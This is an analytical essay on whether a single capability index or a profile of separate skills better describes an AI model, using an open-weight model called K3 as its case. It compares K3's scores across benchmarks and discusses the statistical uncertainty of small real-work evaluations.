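Epoch AI found that scores on different tests largely rise and fall together, which is the best argument for summarizing a model in a single number. K3 provides a small test of this. Before Epoch AI published any K3 results, scaling01 predicted the model's score on Epoch's index from its 57 points on the Artificial Analysis index. The method converts the score to log-odds, ln(0.57/0.43), and fits a straight line between the two indexes for older models. The prediction was 158.3, and Epoch AI's September figure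 was 157.3.

But the prediction's 80% interval ran from 154.5 to 162.0, a range equal to more than six months of progress at the frontier. K3's score on one index was a good guide to which models it belonged with on the other, but not to how many months behind it was.

Readers also need a summary, and an index with published tests and weights makes it harder to pick favourable benchmarks after the results are in. In *Open models recap*, Brand described how, after each release, one side picks benchmarks to show that the new model is at the frontier, and the other picks different ones to show that it is a year behind. A long list of results doesn't prevent this. Moonshot published 35 results, and commentators reduced them to a count of wins.

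A profile of separate skills is useful because an average may not describe any of them well. K3 scored 5 points below Fable 5 on Epoch's index, but voters preferred K3 for web pages, and in hacking it scored less than half as much as leading American models. Such differences can persist. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

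American models have uneven profiles too. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering index. The overall frontier takes about five months to rise six points.

Lambert argued in April that describing the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities a model covers. One of his examples was Google's Gemini 3, which had excellent benchmark scores but played little part in the agent tools people were using.

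AA-Briefcase combines several skills in one test. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 is level with Fable 5 on analysis (1754 against 1744) but behind it on correctness (51% against 56%). On presentation, K3 scored 1471, behind Opus 4.8 (1492) and Sol (1660). Someone who needs polished slides might reasonably choose Sol, although K3 has the higher overall rating.

Each score in a profile rests on fewer questions and so has a larger error, and someone has to decide which skills to list. But K3's results range from a 44-point gap on ExploitBench to first place in web design, a spread far too large to be sampling error around one level of ability. A single index is enough to place K3 just behind the American leaders of the time, but a company choosing a coding model or a government worried about hacking needs the separate results.

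### Checks against real work

There is little evidence about how K3 performs in ordinary jobs. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that early benchmarks might overstate the model's reliability.

Brand used K3 for his own programming and judged it at the level of GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on those tasks. He found its code simpler and easier to read than that of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but Codex caught unusual cases that K3 had missed. GPT-5.4 was about four months older than K3 and GPT-5.5 about three months older, so his impression, though only one user's, is closer to the estimates from Epoch's index than to "a matter of weeks".

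Index scores also leave out time and money. On AA-Briefcase, K3 took an average of 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5, and each task cost $10.57. Part of the delay came from Moonshot's own service, which Brand described as swamped with users.

In November, Epoch AI checked its index against tasks that its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on these tasks, and people graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two nearly tie at the top of Epoch's index.

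The comparison rests on very few tasks. The October round of the same exercise had 11, according to Mantell and Stewart, ranging from graphic design to drafting short research articles. With 11 tasks, the average gap moves by 9 points if one model gets full marks on a single task and the other gets nothing. If the gap between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the 95% margin of error would be about ±17 points, as large as the measured gap.

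The October results are another reason for caution. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two models' predecessors, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had tied for first place at 65%. Either Fable improved greatly within a few weeks while Astra did not improve, or chance and changes in the exercise produced part of the gap.

Another test based on professional work had a different winner. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was relatively weak at software engineering. Lee had found the same weakness in GPT-6 Astra using a quite different set of tests, Epoch's separate indexes for each subject.
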